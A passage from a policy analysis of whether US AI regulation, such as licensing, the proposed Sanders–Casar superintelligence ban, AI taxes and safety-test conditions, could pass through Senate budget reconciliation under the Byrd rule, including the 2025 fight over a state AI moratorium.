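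Criminal penalties in a reconciliation bill are also vulnerable to challenge. In 1990 the Senate's presiding officer ruled out new criminal penalties for breaking workplace safety law, even though the fines would have brought in money. None of the staff Gould interviewed could name a change to criminal law that the parliamentarian had considered and allowed.

The rule also applies to each provision separately, so a new agency's budget might pass while the powers it needed did not. Even funding for existing agencies has to be worded carefully. In 2022 Democrats wanted to fund the Environmental Protection Agency's work under parts of the Clean Air Act "with respect to greenhouse gases". Republicans argued that these words would change the meaning of the Clean Air Act itself, and MacDonough agreed. Democrats then listed the gases that the new provisions covered, which solved the problem. This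 was fairly easy because they mainly wanted to spend money. The sponsors of an AI licensing law would want the power to refuse a licence, which seems hard to redraft as spending.

### Overruling the parliamentarian

MacDonough only advises the presiding officer, who is the vice president or a senator from the majority. That officer could ignore her and allow a provision she thinks breaks the Byrd rule. Opponents could appeal to the full Senate, but they would need 60 votes to reverse the decision. Weil notes that the majority could also end the appeal by tabling it, which takes only a simple majority.

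A united party with 50 senators and the vice president could therefore put an AI licensing law into a reconciliation bill and keep it there if it were willing to disregard the parliamentarian, because no other rule would stop it.

Replacing the parliamentarian is a less direct way to get the same result. Republican majority leaders did this twice around the turn of the century. Bob Dole brought back a former parliamentarian in 1995, and Trent Lott later dismissed him. The reversal on Arctic drilling followed the first change, so a replacement can alter the rulings.

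Senate leaders have mostly refused to override the parliamentarian. Ted Cruz suggested ignoring her in 2015 to repeal the Affordable Care Act, and Sanders proposed it in 2021 to raise the minimum wage, but neither persuaded his party's leaders. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said in 2021 that neither party had ignored a ruling since 1975. In early 2025 John Thune, the Republican majority leader, called overruling the parliamentarian "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

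Their main reason is probably self-interest. Senate majorities are small and short-lived, and a party that weakens the Byrd rule has to expect its opponents to take advantage of the change when they regain control. Gould suggests that a party might become less cautious if it expected to hold the Senate for long. An adverse ruling can also be convenient for leaders whose members are divided, as Democrats were over the minimum wage.

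The custom is weaker than Cornyn's remark implies. In May 2025 Senate Republicans used the Congressional Review Act to cancel California's permission to set its own vehicle emission rules, although MacDonough had advised that the Act did not cover it. Thune denied that this amounted to overruling her. A few weeks later, Republicans used the Budget Committee chairman's authority over estimates to count the extension of their 2017 tax cuts as costing almost nothing, and avoided asking MacDonough to decide. Neither episode changed what counts as merely incidental, but in both, a majority that cared enough about the result found a way around her.

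### Annual funding through reconciliation in 2026

Congress normally pays for federal agencies through annual appropriations bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate and so give the minority some influence over how agencies behave. In 2026 Democrats used that influence to demand restrictions on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Border Patrol. Republicans responded by putting several years of money for immigration enforcement into a reconciliation bill, as Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) describes. The House cleared the bill on 9 June.

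The 2025 law had already given the Department of Homeland Security an extra $191 billion, including $75 billion for ICE. Reconciliation usually deals with mandatory spending, which continues without an annual vote. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Introduction to Budget "Reconciliation"* explains that earlier bills had also added money for programmes that Congress funds annually. That money counted as mandatory because the committees that write the underlying laws provided it, not the appropriations committees. The new step in 2026 was to use the technique in place of the annual bill, specifically to avoid the other party's conditions. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, called this "a bad practice" but blamed Senate Democrats most.

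MacDonough still advised against some of what Republicans wanted, including $1 billion for the Secret Service connected to President Trump's planned White House ballroom and a proposal to require voters to show identification. Ferris (2026), in *Senate Republicans drop Trump ballroom funding from immigration bill*, reported on 3 June that Republicans had formally removed the ballroom security money. Trump called for Thune to fire MacDonough immediately. Thune defended her, saying of the rulings that "we lose a few, we win a few".

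By November Republicans were considering a large defence package on the same party-line basis. Thune said on 18 November that it was an "open question" whether they had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*).

The 2026 bill expanded the use of reconciliation for spending, where the process was already most flexible. A party that controls Congress and the presidency could probably use the same method to fund several years of government testing of AI models without any minority votes. The voter identification ruling suggests that the party would still need 60 votes, or have to overrule the parliamentarian, to require companies to submit their models for testing.

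## A direct test: the AI provision in the 2025 budget bill

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use reconciliation to stop states from regulating AI. Although they wanted to prevent limits on AI, their attempt is the closest there has been to a test of making AI policy through the budget process. MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, approved the provision, which surprised nearly everyone involved. Ten days later the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

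### The House's ten-year ban

The idea dates from May 2024, when Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that states hold off on AI laws for a "learning period". According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. Supporters said that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules while competing with China. Some of the companies wanted a national framework, even a voluntary one, to replace the state laws, but the House bill did not include one.

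The House passed the bill in May 2025 by a single vote. Its AI section barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI for ten years, with an exception for criminal law. Weil, a law professor, argued a few days later that this plainly broke the Byrd rule. State AI laws might slightly change what federal agencies pay for AI products, but he considered any such effect far too remote to satisfy the rule.

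The House bill also gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize its own AI and computer systems, so the best defence of the ban was that it was a necessary term or condition of that spending. Weil thought it absurd to claim that the department could not modernize its systems unless states suspended their AI laws for a decade. He added that the minimum wage and immigration proposals MacDonough rejected in 2021 would have affected the budget much more directly than the AI ban.

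Weil also doubted that Republican leaders would overrule MacDonough, because Thune had refused to do so even for border security and taxes, which mattered far more to the party. MacDonough never gave public advice on the House version because senators rewrote it first. It is therefore not certain that it would have failed, though the rewrite suggests that its supporters expected it to.

### A condition on broadband money

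Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a new version on 5 June. According to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025), it replaced the ban with an offer to states of a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, available only if they paused their own AI regulation for ten years. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which already had $42.45 billion for extending internet access.

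Cruz's staff then revised the text to tie it more closely to the budget. Axios (2025) reported that the "moratorium" became a "temporary pause" and that a new item set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts. People familiar with the talks said the $25 million helped, and Democratic staff said parts of the section now had a small budget effect of their own. Even some who wanted a pause disliked the method. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD*, called it "a blunt instrument" that connected unrelated policies.

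On 21 June MacDonough advised that the provision complied with the Byrd rule. Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn had expected it to fail. Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a Senate aide and was lobbying against the provision, told Obsolete that he had "never seen that before". MacDonough's reasoning is not public, but the result fits her usual leniency towards conditions that people can decline.

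It was still unclear how much money a state would risk by refusing. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Bullock and Arnold (2025) found in *The AI Moratorium* that the draft also let the Commerce Department take back BEAD money from states that broke the pause, whenever it had awarded the money. In an example from a Senate Commerce Committee document, the department could cancel the $317 million due to Utah and then offer it again with the AI pause as a condition. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had agreed to the pause.

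MacDonough reopened the question on 26 June. The next day Senate Democrats announced her revised advice that the provision was acceptable "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million" (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*). Cruz's final text may not have met this requirement. A state that turned down the new money would keep its existing award. But a state that took any of the new money and then broke the pause could lose its existing award too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

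Her second answer made the offer much easier to refuse. If shared equally among the 50 states, the $500 million would come to $10 million each, compared with nearly $850 million each from the main programme. Obsolete calculated that the main award was worth 22 per cent of Montana's state budget but only 0.3 per cent of New York's. The condition would therefore have worked best on small rural states, which were less likely to regulate AI anyway, while California and New York could have ignored it at little cost. Making the policy a condition on spending got it past the Byrd rule, but it also turned a ban that applied to all 50 states into a modest grant that any of them could decline.

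### Whether the same drafting could limit developers

Supporters of limits on frontier AI could copy Cruz's method by offering developers money if they accept a licence or a cap on training. But developers may not want the money. Many states need help paying for rural broadband, whereas Microsoft and Meta each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. A company that thought it was close to building something extremely valuable would be the least likely to accept, and it is also the company most important to limit.

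A party might do better to make the offer to states. If a grant can properly require states to promise not to enforce AI laws, it can presumably require them to promise to enforce such laws. Congress could pay states to license the training of frontier models, and developers in states that accepted would be legally required to comply. California might be willing, since its legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, though the governor vetoed it. But developers could move their training to states that had refused the grant, and states competing for data centres would have good reason to refuse it. Nobody has asked MacDonough about such a condition, and she might see it as mainly regulatory.

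Congress may also be limited in how it could enforce the bargain. Cruz's text flatly prohibited a state that took the money from enforcing AI laws, so an AI company could probably have asked a court to block those laws. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argue that this went beyond a condition of the grant, because the company was not a party to the grant. MacDonough apparently never ruled on the point. If Arnold and Bullock are right, a Congress that used a budget bill to pay states to regulate AI could hold them to it only by withholding the money.

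### The Republican revolt

Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025. An amendment to remove the AI provision needed a simple majority, so it could pass with the votes of all 47 Democrats and four Republicans. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republicans who openly opposed the provision: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

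Some Republican opponents distrusted the big technology companies, while others objected to Congress overriding the states. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill without knowing the provision was in it, said she would oppose the whole bill if the provision came back. Supporters included Microsoft, Meta, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House adviser David Sacks.

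Blackburn wanted to protect state laws such as Tennessee's Elvis Act, which bans using AI to mimic musicians' voices without consent. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt laws on child safety online and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A coalition of more than 130 organizations objected that many of these laws burden AI by design, so companies could challenge nearly any of them in court. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which supported the pause, thought the new wording made such laws more likely to survive.

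The deal lasted about a day. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, by Tina Nguyen, describes how the conservative activist Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon spent 30 June attacking it on Bannon's show. Davis said 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged the White House to keep President Trump from endorsing the deal. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, by Andrews, reports that Cruz told the Senate Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". But Trump never backed it in public. That evening Blackburn pulled out, saying the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

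### The real margin

Nguyen reports that the provision seemed to have enough votes on the morning of 30 June. Once Blackburn joined Hawley and Paul, the Senate was split about 50–50. A tie would still have saved the provision, because an amendment fails on a tie. Then Susan Collins of Maine opposed it too. This count leaves out Johnson, so the provision may have been in trouble earlier than its supporters thought.

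Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) lists Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only vote against removal. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. He had suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

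The result greatly overstates the opposition. Chilson said that the real contest had been very close, and that party leaders, knowing they had lost, wanted a unanimous vote to reunite Republicans before the vote on the whole bill. He had a motive to play down the defeat, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposed the pause, accepted his explanation in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*.

Cruz went further and told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Nobody can check this, because the Senate never voted on the amendment containing the compromise. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records that it was withdrawn on 1 July. The Senate never voted on the House's flat ban either. The 99 votes show only that almost no senator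 wanted to defend the provision once it was sure to lose.

### An issue the party had not settled

Just after noon the same day, the Senate passed the bill by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. Collins, Paul and Tillis were the only Republicans to vote against it. The party was united enough to pass a very large tax and spending bill, but not to keep the AI provision in it. Opponents of the provision had worried that Thune would put it back in a final amendment, forcing them to either accept it or vote against the entire bill. Restoring it would have been a serious risk, because one more Republican defection would have defeated the bill.

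Democrats kept bargaining with Manchin in 2022 because climate was one of their party's main aims. Few Republicans saw overriding state AI laws as a main aim, and the party gave up the provision overnight. This supports the view that a cause does better once a party adopts it. Limits on AI would be just as easy to drop from a future tax bill unless the majority party cared about them roughly as much as Democrats cared about climate.

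The Republicans who rebelled would not necessarily vote for limits, though. Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone in the debate mentioned catastrophic risks from AI. The Republican critics talked mostly about child safety, copyright, privacy and the power of technology companies. Paul objected to federal overreach, and he could object to a federal licensing law on the same grounds. Cornyn had concerns about the pause but was also reluctant to have Congress regulate AI, because he doubted it could keep up with the technology. Opponents of the provision could defeat it without agreeing on a replacement, but a majority for limits would have to agree on which limits to pass.

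The administration kept trying to restrain the states. In November 2025 UnHerd (2025) reported that the administration and technology lobbyists were trying to put the moratorium into a defence bill. The White House later ordered the agency that runs BEAD to deny leftover broadband money to states with "onerous AI laws", as far as federal law allows. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications* puts that money at more than $20 billion, over 40 times the sum to which MacDonough had limited Cruz's condition. Several state attorneys general have said they are willing to sue if the agency withholds it.

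## Proposed AI laws measured against the budget rules

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed an outright ban on the most powerful AI systems and at least five taxes on the industry. No majority has yet tried to put any of these proposals into a reconciliation bill, so how each would fare under the Byrd rule has to be inferred from MacDonough's advice on other subjects.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

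Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who developed or deployed such a system could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves it.

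The bill goes further than its title suggests by also banning systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), which opposes the bill, points out that the first trait on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate such research. If they are right, the ban would cover products that companies already sell.

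This part of the bill is a plain prohibition, so it would probably fail the Byrd rule's first test. If the sponsors added fines, or argued that a ban changes how much tax AI companies pay, MacDonough would very likely call the money merely incidental, since it would be minor compared with the decision to end an industry's main line of research. The prison terms would also face the separate objection to new criminal penalties.

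The pause would fare no better under the budget rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors might describe the pause as a condition of the department's funding, but that argument is no stronger than the similar one Weil rejected for the House's 2025 ban on state AI laws, because a department can hire staff and write rules whether or not companies are training models.

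A party could probably fund the new department's salaries and computers with 50 votes if it worded the provision carefully, since these are plainly federal spending. The department's powers would be harder to pass this way because they are not mainly about money, and MacDonough's office is stricter with new programmes than with changes to old ones. Developers would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a model. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. The third test, on committee jurisdiction, could also cause trouble, since a department this broad would overlap several committees' work.

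If the budget rules allowed the funding but not the powers, the agency could request a developer's plans but could not require the developer to hand them over.

Passing the whole bill would therefore take 60 votes, or a majority willing to overrule the parliamentarian. Opponents of a regulator normally try to cut its budget. If the bill passed with 60 votes, however, a smaller budget would prolong the pause, so the AI industry's allies in later Congresses would want to staff the department as fast as possible.

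Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would only stop recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Shortening the prohibition would not make it more budgetary, so this is a plan for reaching 60 votes. The new bill would need to define recursive self-improvement better than the September bill does, since Reason found the term there only once, with no explanation of what it covers.

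Two other bills would face the same problem. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres, which is again a prohibition. Josh Hawley's bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour and would fine developers at least $1 million for each day they failed to comply. A company that refused for a year would owe at least $365 million. That is real revenue, but the fine exists to enforce the testing, and MacDonough would probably treat it as enforcement.

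### What the proposed taxes would do

The taxes suit the procedure much better, because each would move money or other assets directly from private companies to the government.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | AI tokens at 2 per cent or AI revenue at 3 per cent, whichever yields more | A public jobs programme |
| Warren | Energy that data centres use | Health care, jobs and education |
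| Wyden | Data-centre operators, who would also lose some tax breaks | Help for displaced workers |
| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits" | Job programmes and higher unemployment benefits |
| Sanders | AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales, which would hand over a one-time 50 per cent stake | Payments to the public, housing, health care and education |

Casar's plan has the clearest rates. A company would owe 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever was higher. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes, and developers already count them to bill customers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that these rates would apply while unemployment was 5 per cent or lower, and would increase as unemployment rose above that. In an interview quoted by TaxProf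 Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. A company with $20 billion of AI revenue would owe $600 million, or more if its tokens were worth over $30 billion, perhaps because it gave much of its service away.

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar presents the tax as a way to protect workers and make large AI companies pay their share. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that it should also slow job losses, so he sees it partly as a deterrent. But the tax would deter layoffs, and only roughly, so a model that could help someone design a virus without putting anyone out of work would leave the rate at its lowest level. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) describes the taxpayers as companies that develop general-purpose models or sell access to them. A developer that kept its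 most capable model for its own researchers would have no sales of that model to tax, although it might still owe tax if the law counted tokens that a company uses itself.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use alongside a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a data-centre electricity tax, which the Congressional Record on GovInfo lists as H.R. 10102. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity, so a tax like this would raise its cost, but it would also raise the cost of the data centre's other work by the same proportion, including routine work with no safety risk.

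The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes draft legislation that Ron Wyden released in October 2026. It would impose an excise tax on data-centre operators to pay for worker assistance, and end several of the tax breaks those operators use. A companion bill would extend unemployment insurance to gig workers and pay people who are retraining after AI displaced them. Schumer's co-sponsorship of the companion bill matters for its chances in a future budget bill, because party leaders decide what goes into the package.

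Mark Kelly of Arizona would put the proceeds of his three taxes into an "AI Horizon Fund", which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) adds that unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 per cent of lost wages for 26 weeks. His excess-profits tax might miss the best-known developers at first. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

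The taxes and spending in these plans should mostly pass the Byrd rule, though other parts, such as the rules for a new agency, could draw objections. The plans were also designed for a different problem. The 34 taxes Ramzanali lists cover chips, data, robots, layoffs and much else, and their aims include paying for public services, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power. None is a tax on training a model or on failing a safety test. Sanders and Casar have each sponsored a tax as well as the ban, and they evidently do not expect either measure to replace the other. When they announced the ban on 3 September, they talked about AI that escapes human control, hacks into other companies' systems or helps to create new viruses.

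### A levy that would buy votes in the boardroom

Sanders's stock levy comes closest to combining a tax with control over what companies build. It would put half of each large AI company's shares into a public fund, which could vote the shares but never sell them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that this would give the public "the ability to prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives". The text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds the levy to the tax code as an excise tax, which at least gives it the right form for reconciliation.

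Sanders estimated that the fund would initially pay each person about $1,000 a year, or $340 billion in total for roughly 340 million Americans. The fund could spend only 5 per cent of its shares' average value each year, so the shares would have to be worth nearly $7 trillion. The money is supposed to come from dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many of these companies currently make no profit.

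Opponents would say that the real purpose was to put the government in charge of an industry. It is hard to predict how MacDonough would rule. A transfer of trillions of dollars in assets is not obviously an incidental budget effect, but the immigration plan failed despite the large sums involved. She might let the fund own stock and collect dividends but not vote on how companies are run, which would eliminate the plan's safety value.

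Even with the votes, the levy would limit AI only if the fund's managers wanted limits. The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, with Senate confirmation. President Trump has shown interest in federal stakes in AI companies, but he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A board that agreed with him could use its votes to make companies develop AI faster.

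### A tax meant to stop training

A party could tax dangerous work directly by charging developers for each large training run. The tax would raise money only if some developers went ahead with their runs and paid it.

If companies planned ten training runs costing $2 billion each, a 10 per cent tax would add $200 million to each run. The tax would raise $2 billion if all ten went ahead, but a tax high enough to make companies cancel them all would raise nothing.

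Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much profit developers expect from the runs. Suppose the least promising run has an expected pre-tax profit of $1 billion, the next $2 billion, and so on up to $10 billion for the best. Each developer goes ahead if the expected profit is larger than the tax.

| Tax on each run | Tax as a share of its cost | Runs that go ahead | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
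| $0.2 billion | 10 per cent | 10 | $2 billion |
| $2.5 billion | 125 per cent | 8 | $20 billion |
| $5.5 billion | 275 per cent | 5 | $27.5 billion |
| $8.5 billion | 425 per cent | 2 | $17 billion |
| $10.5 billion | 525 per cent | 0 | $0 |

In this example, raising the tax increases revenue until about half the runs have been stopped, then reduces it. A tax that halved the number of runs would raise $27.5 billion and look clearly budgetary. Past that point, each further cancellation weakens the case for calling it a revenue measure. A tax that stopped every run would raise nothing, so it might fail the first test as well as the one on incidental effects. The Medicare drug tax was backed by savings from a spending programme, but cancelling private training runs would save the government nothing comparable.

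So a party with 50 senators might be able to enact a fairly severe tax on training, though not a prohibitive one. Developers would cancel the least profitable runs first, and the two that would go ahead despite an $8.5 billion charge are those expected to earn the most. If the most valuable models are also the most capable and the most dangerous, halving the number of runs would reduce the danger by much less than half.

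Supporters could start with a modest tax and raise it in later budget bills, because MacDonough has been lenient towards changes in existing programmes. The next majority could just as easily cut it to $0, as Republicans did with the tax on silencers. A training tax would also need a threshold low enough to cover more than a handful of companies, because her office objects to narrow targets.

Precursor traits would make a poor basis for a tax, because deciding whether a model has one, such as the ability to deceive people, is a scientific judgement and often a contested one. An auditor can more easily check how much computing power a company bought or how much it spent on a training run. But under a tax on computing power, a company that found a more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model and pay less.

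### Waiving the tax for developers that pass safety tests

Congress could try to tie a tax to safety, for example by charging $1 billion for every large training run and waiving the charge if the model passed a set of safety tests. A developer would weigh the $1 billion against the delay and extra work of passing. The tax would raise $2 billion if eight of ten models passed and nothing if all ten did, even though that is the result Congress would want.

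The Inflation Reduction Act offers two partial precedents, the wage condition on clean-energy credits and the methane charge's exemption for facilities that met separate federal standards. Both suggest that a tax provision can reward good conduct, though opponents may never have challenged the exemption. Companies could decline the benefit attached to the wage condition, but a training tax would apply to every developer that took no action.

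The methane exemption also relied on standards that an existing agency was already writing. Congress has not created a comparable system of mandatory standards for frontier models. It could write the tests into the tax code, where they would soon be out of date, or direct an agency to design them, which looks a lot like creating a new regulator. Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department do the testing, but a reconciliation bill could more safely give that department money than new authority over private companies.

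The tax authority would collect the charge and rely on the testers' results. Any developer rich enough to pay could refuse the tests, train the model and use it. Timing is also a problem, because testers can't examine a finished model until training ends. Congress could require payment when training began and a refund if the model passed. This would give developers a reason to cooperate, but a dangerous model would already exist by the time it failed.

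### Withdrawing tax breaks

Congress could instead take existing tax breaks away from developers that refused to take the tests or failed them. Wyden's draft would end bonus depreciation, opportunity-zone benefits and research credits for data centres generally. Making the loss of those breaks depend on safety would require only a small change in drafting. Of all the conditional designs, this one probably has the best chance under the Byrd rule, because it closely resembles the wage condition and any tax break it withdrew would directly raise money for the Treasury.

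A lot of money seems to be at stake. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. But some of these breaks are worth less to a company than they appear. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. If it buys $10 billion of chips and deducts everything in the first year, it saves $2.1 billion at the 21 per cent corporate rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total at $420 million a year. At 8 per cent interest, the delay would cost it about $290 million, or 3 per cent of the chips' price.

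An unprofitable developer would lose even less, because it has no tax bill to reduce, so OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore the condition for now. Congress might reach them by denying the tax break to any data-centre owner that rented computing power to a developer that had not done the required testing. Profitable owners such as Microsoft and Amazon would then have to ask developers for proof of testing, which the tax authority could check in an audit. A developer could still offer to pay enough extra rent to cover the owner's loss.

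### Conditions on federal contracts and computing

The 2025 funding condition showed that MacDonough would let Congress attach AI policy to new money. A majority might set aside $5 billion for agencies to buy AI services, but only from developers whose models had passed the tests. It could set the same condition for anyone who wanted time on government supercomputers. Under her revised advice about broadband money, such conditions could apply only to new funds, not to existing contracts.

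Agencies would enforce this themselves by refusing or cancelling contracts. A company that lied about its test results to win a contract could also face penalties under existing fraud law, so the bill would not need to create new crimes. These are practical advantages over a new licensing system.

A developer could avoid the contract conditions by selling to other customers. In the earlier example, the company expecting a $10 billion profit from one run would not give it up for a share of $5 billion in federal sales. The offer of computing power has a worse flaw. It would appeal mostly to universities and small firms that cannot afford their own, while the companies able to train a frontier model would need it least. Contract conditions might still spread good practice among developers that wanted government business and had no strong objection to testing, but they would not stop a developer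 that strongly objected.

### Whether a price is worth having

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for stronger taxation to deal with inequality from AI, and Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would willingly pay a 10 per cent tax on tokens. Their support would make a tax easier to pass, but it also gives critics of using taxes to limit AI an argument, because it suggests that a tax at this level would not change much about what companies build.

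Companies could also move abroad to avoid a tax. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". The risk depends on the tax's design and size. A levy on sales to American customers would apply wherever the developer trained the model, but companies could avoid a levy on training runs or electricity by training overseas. Adding $200 million to a $2 billion run probably would not persuade many companies to build new data centres overseas, but a charge of $5.5 billion might. Sanders's stock levy includes rules against moving offshore, and a training tax would need them too.

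A domestic ban has the same weakness, and Casar has said that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill at least directs the government to seek one. An instruction to negotiate has no budget effect, so a tax bill could not include it.

The most serious objection is still that a developer could pay the charge and carry on. That is tolerable with pollution, because each tonne does a little damage and any reduction helps, but it is not tolerable if a single model could cause a catastrophe.

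Supporters of a tax can accept all this and still want one, because they want to slow AI down and Rounds himself complains that a tax would do so. Fewer training runs, or longer gaps between them, would give researchers more time to study each model before the next appeared. In the example, the 10 per cent tax does not lead companies to cancel any runs, so any slowing would have to come from higher rates or from companies delaying runs they were unsure about.

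A tax would also give the government information, because developers would have to report their large training runs to the tax authority. A reporting duty that exists to collect revenue has a fair chance of surviving the Byrd rule. But federal law keeps tax returns confidential, so Congress would have to let safety officials see them, and opponents could object that this access had nothing to do with collecting the tax.

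Even the 10 per cent tax would raise $2 billion, enough to hire a large testing staff and buy the computers they need. Developers could refuse the staff access, and the office's income would shrink if the tax discouraged training, unless Congress funded it some other way. But a trained staff and working tests take years to assemble, and if 60 senators later agreed to make testing compulsory, they could give the power to an office that already had both.

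## Election results, other one-party routes and the time they would take

Any of these taxes would also need a president willing to sign it. Republicans control the presidency and both chambers only until 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected in November 2026 takes over. Mann (2026), in *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, reports a 56 to 44 Democratic majority in the new Senate. By 5 December, Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173, with two Louisiana districts going to a runoff. Donald Trump stays in office until 20 January 2029, so neither party can have another trifecta before then.

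### Why reconciliation does not avoid a veto

The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other. On 8 January 2016, President Obama vetoed a Republican reconciliation bill that would have cut the Affordable Care Act's mandate penalty to $0. The House voted 241 to 186 on 2 February to override the veto, 44 votes short of the required two-thirds.

The effort was still of some use to Republicans, who learned what the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, would accept and applied it in their 2017 tax law. Democrats could do something similar in 2027 or 2028 by putting a tax on large training runs into a reconciliation bill, which MacDonough would have to advise on. Trump could veto the bill, but a future majority would know whether such a tax complied with the Byrd rule.

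If every member voted, Democrats would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Independent Voter News notes that they are 11 votes short in the Senate. In the House, they would need 28 to 30 Republicans, depending on the Louisiana runoffs.

Trump has given them little reason to expect a signature. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that in September he answered calls for AI guardrails by saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards light rules. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and welcomes that outcome, but people who want strict limits also have to account for a veto. Until 2029, a federal AI law will contain roughly what Trump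 is willing to sign, or what two-thirds of both chambers will pass over his veto.

### The third reconciliation bill

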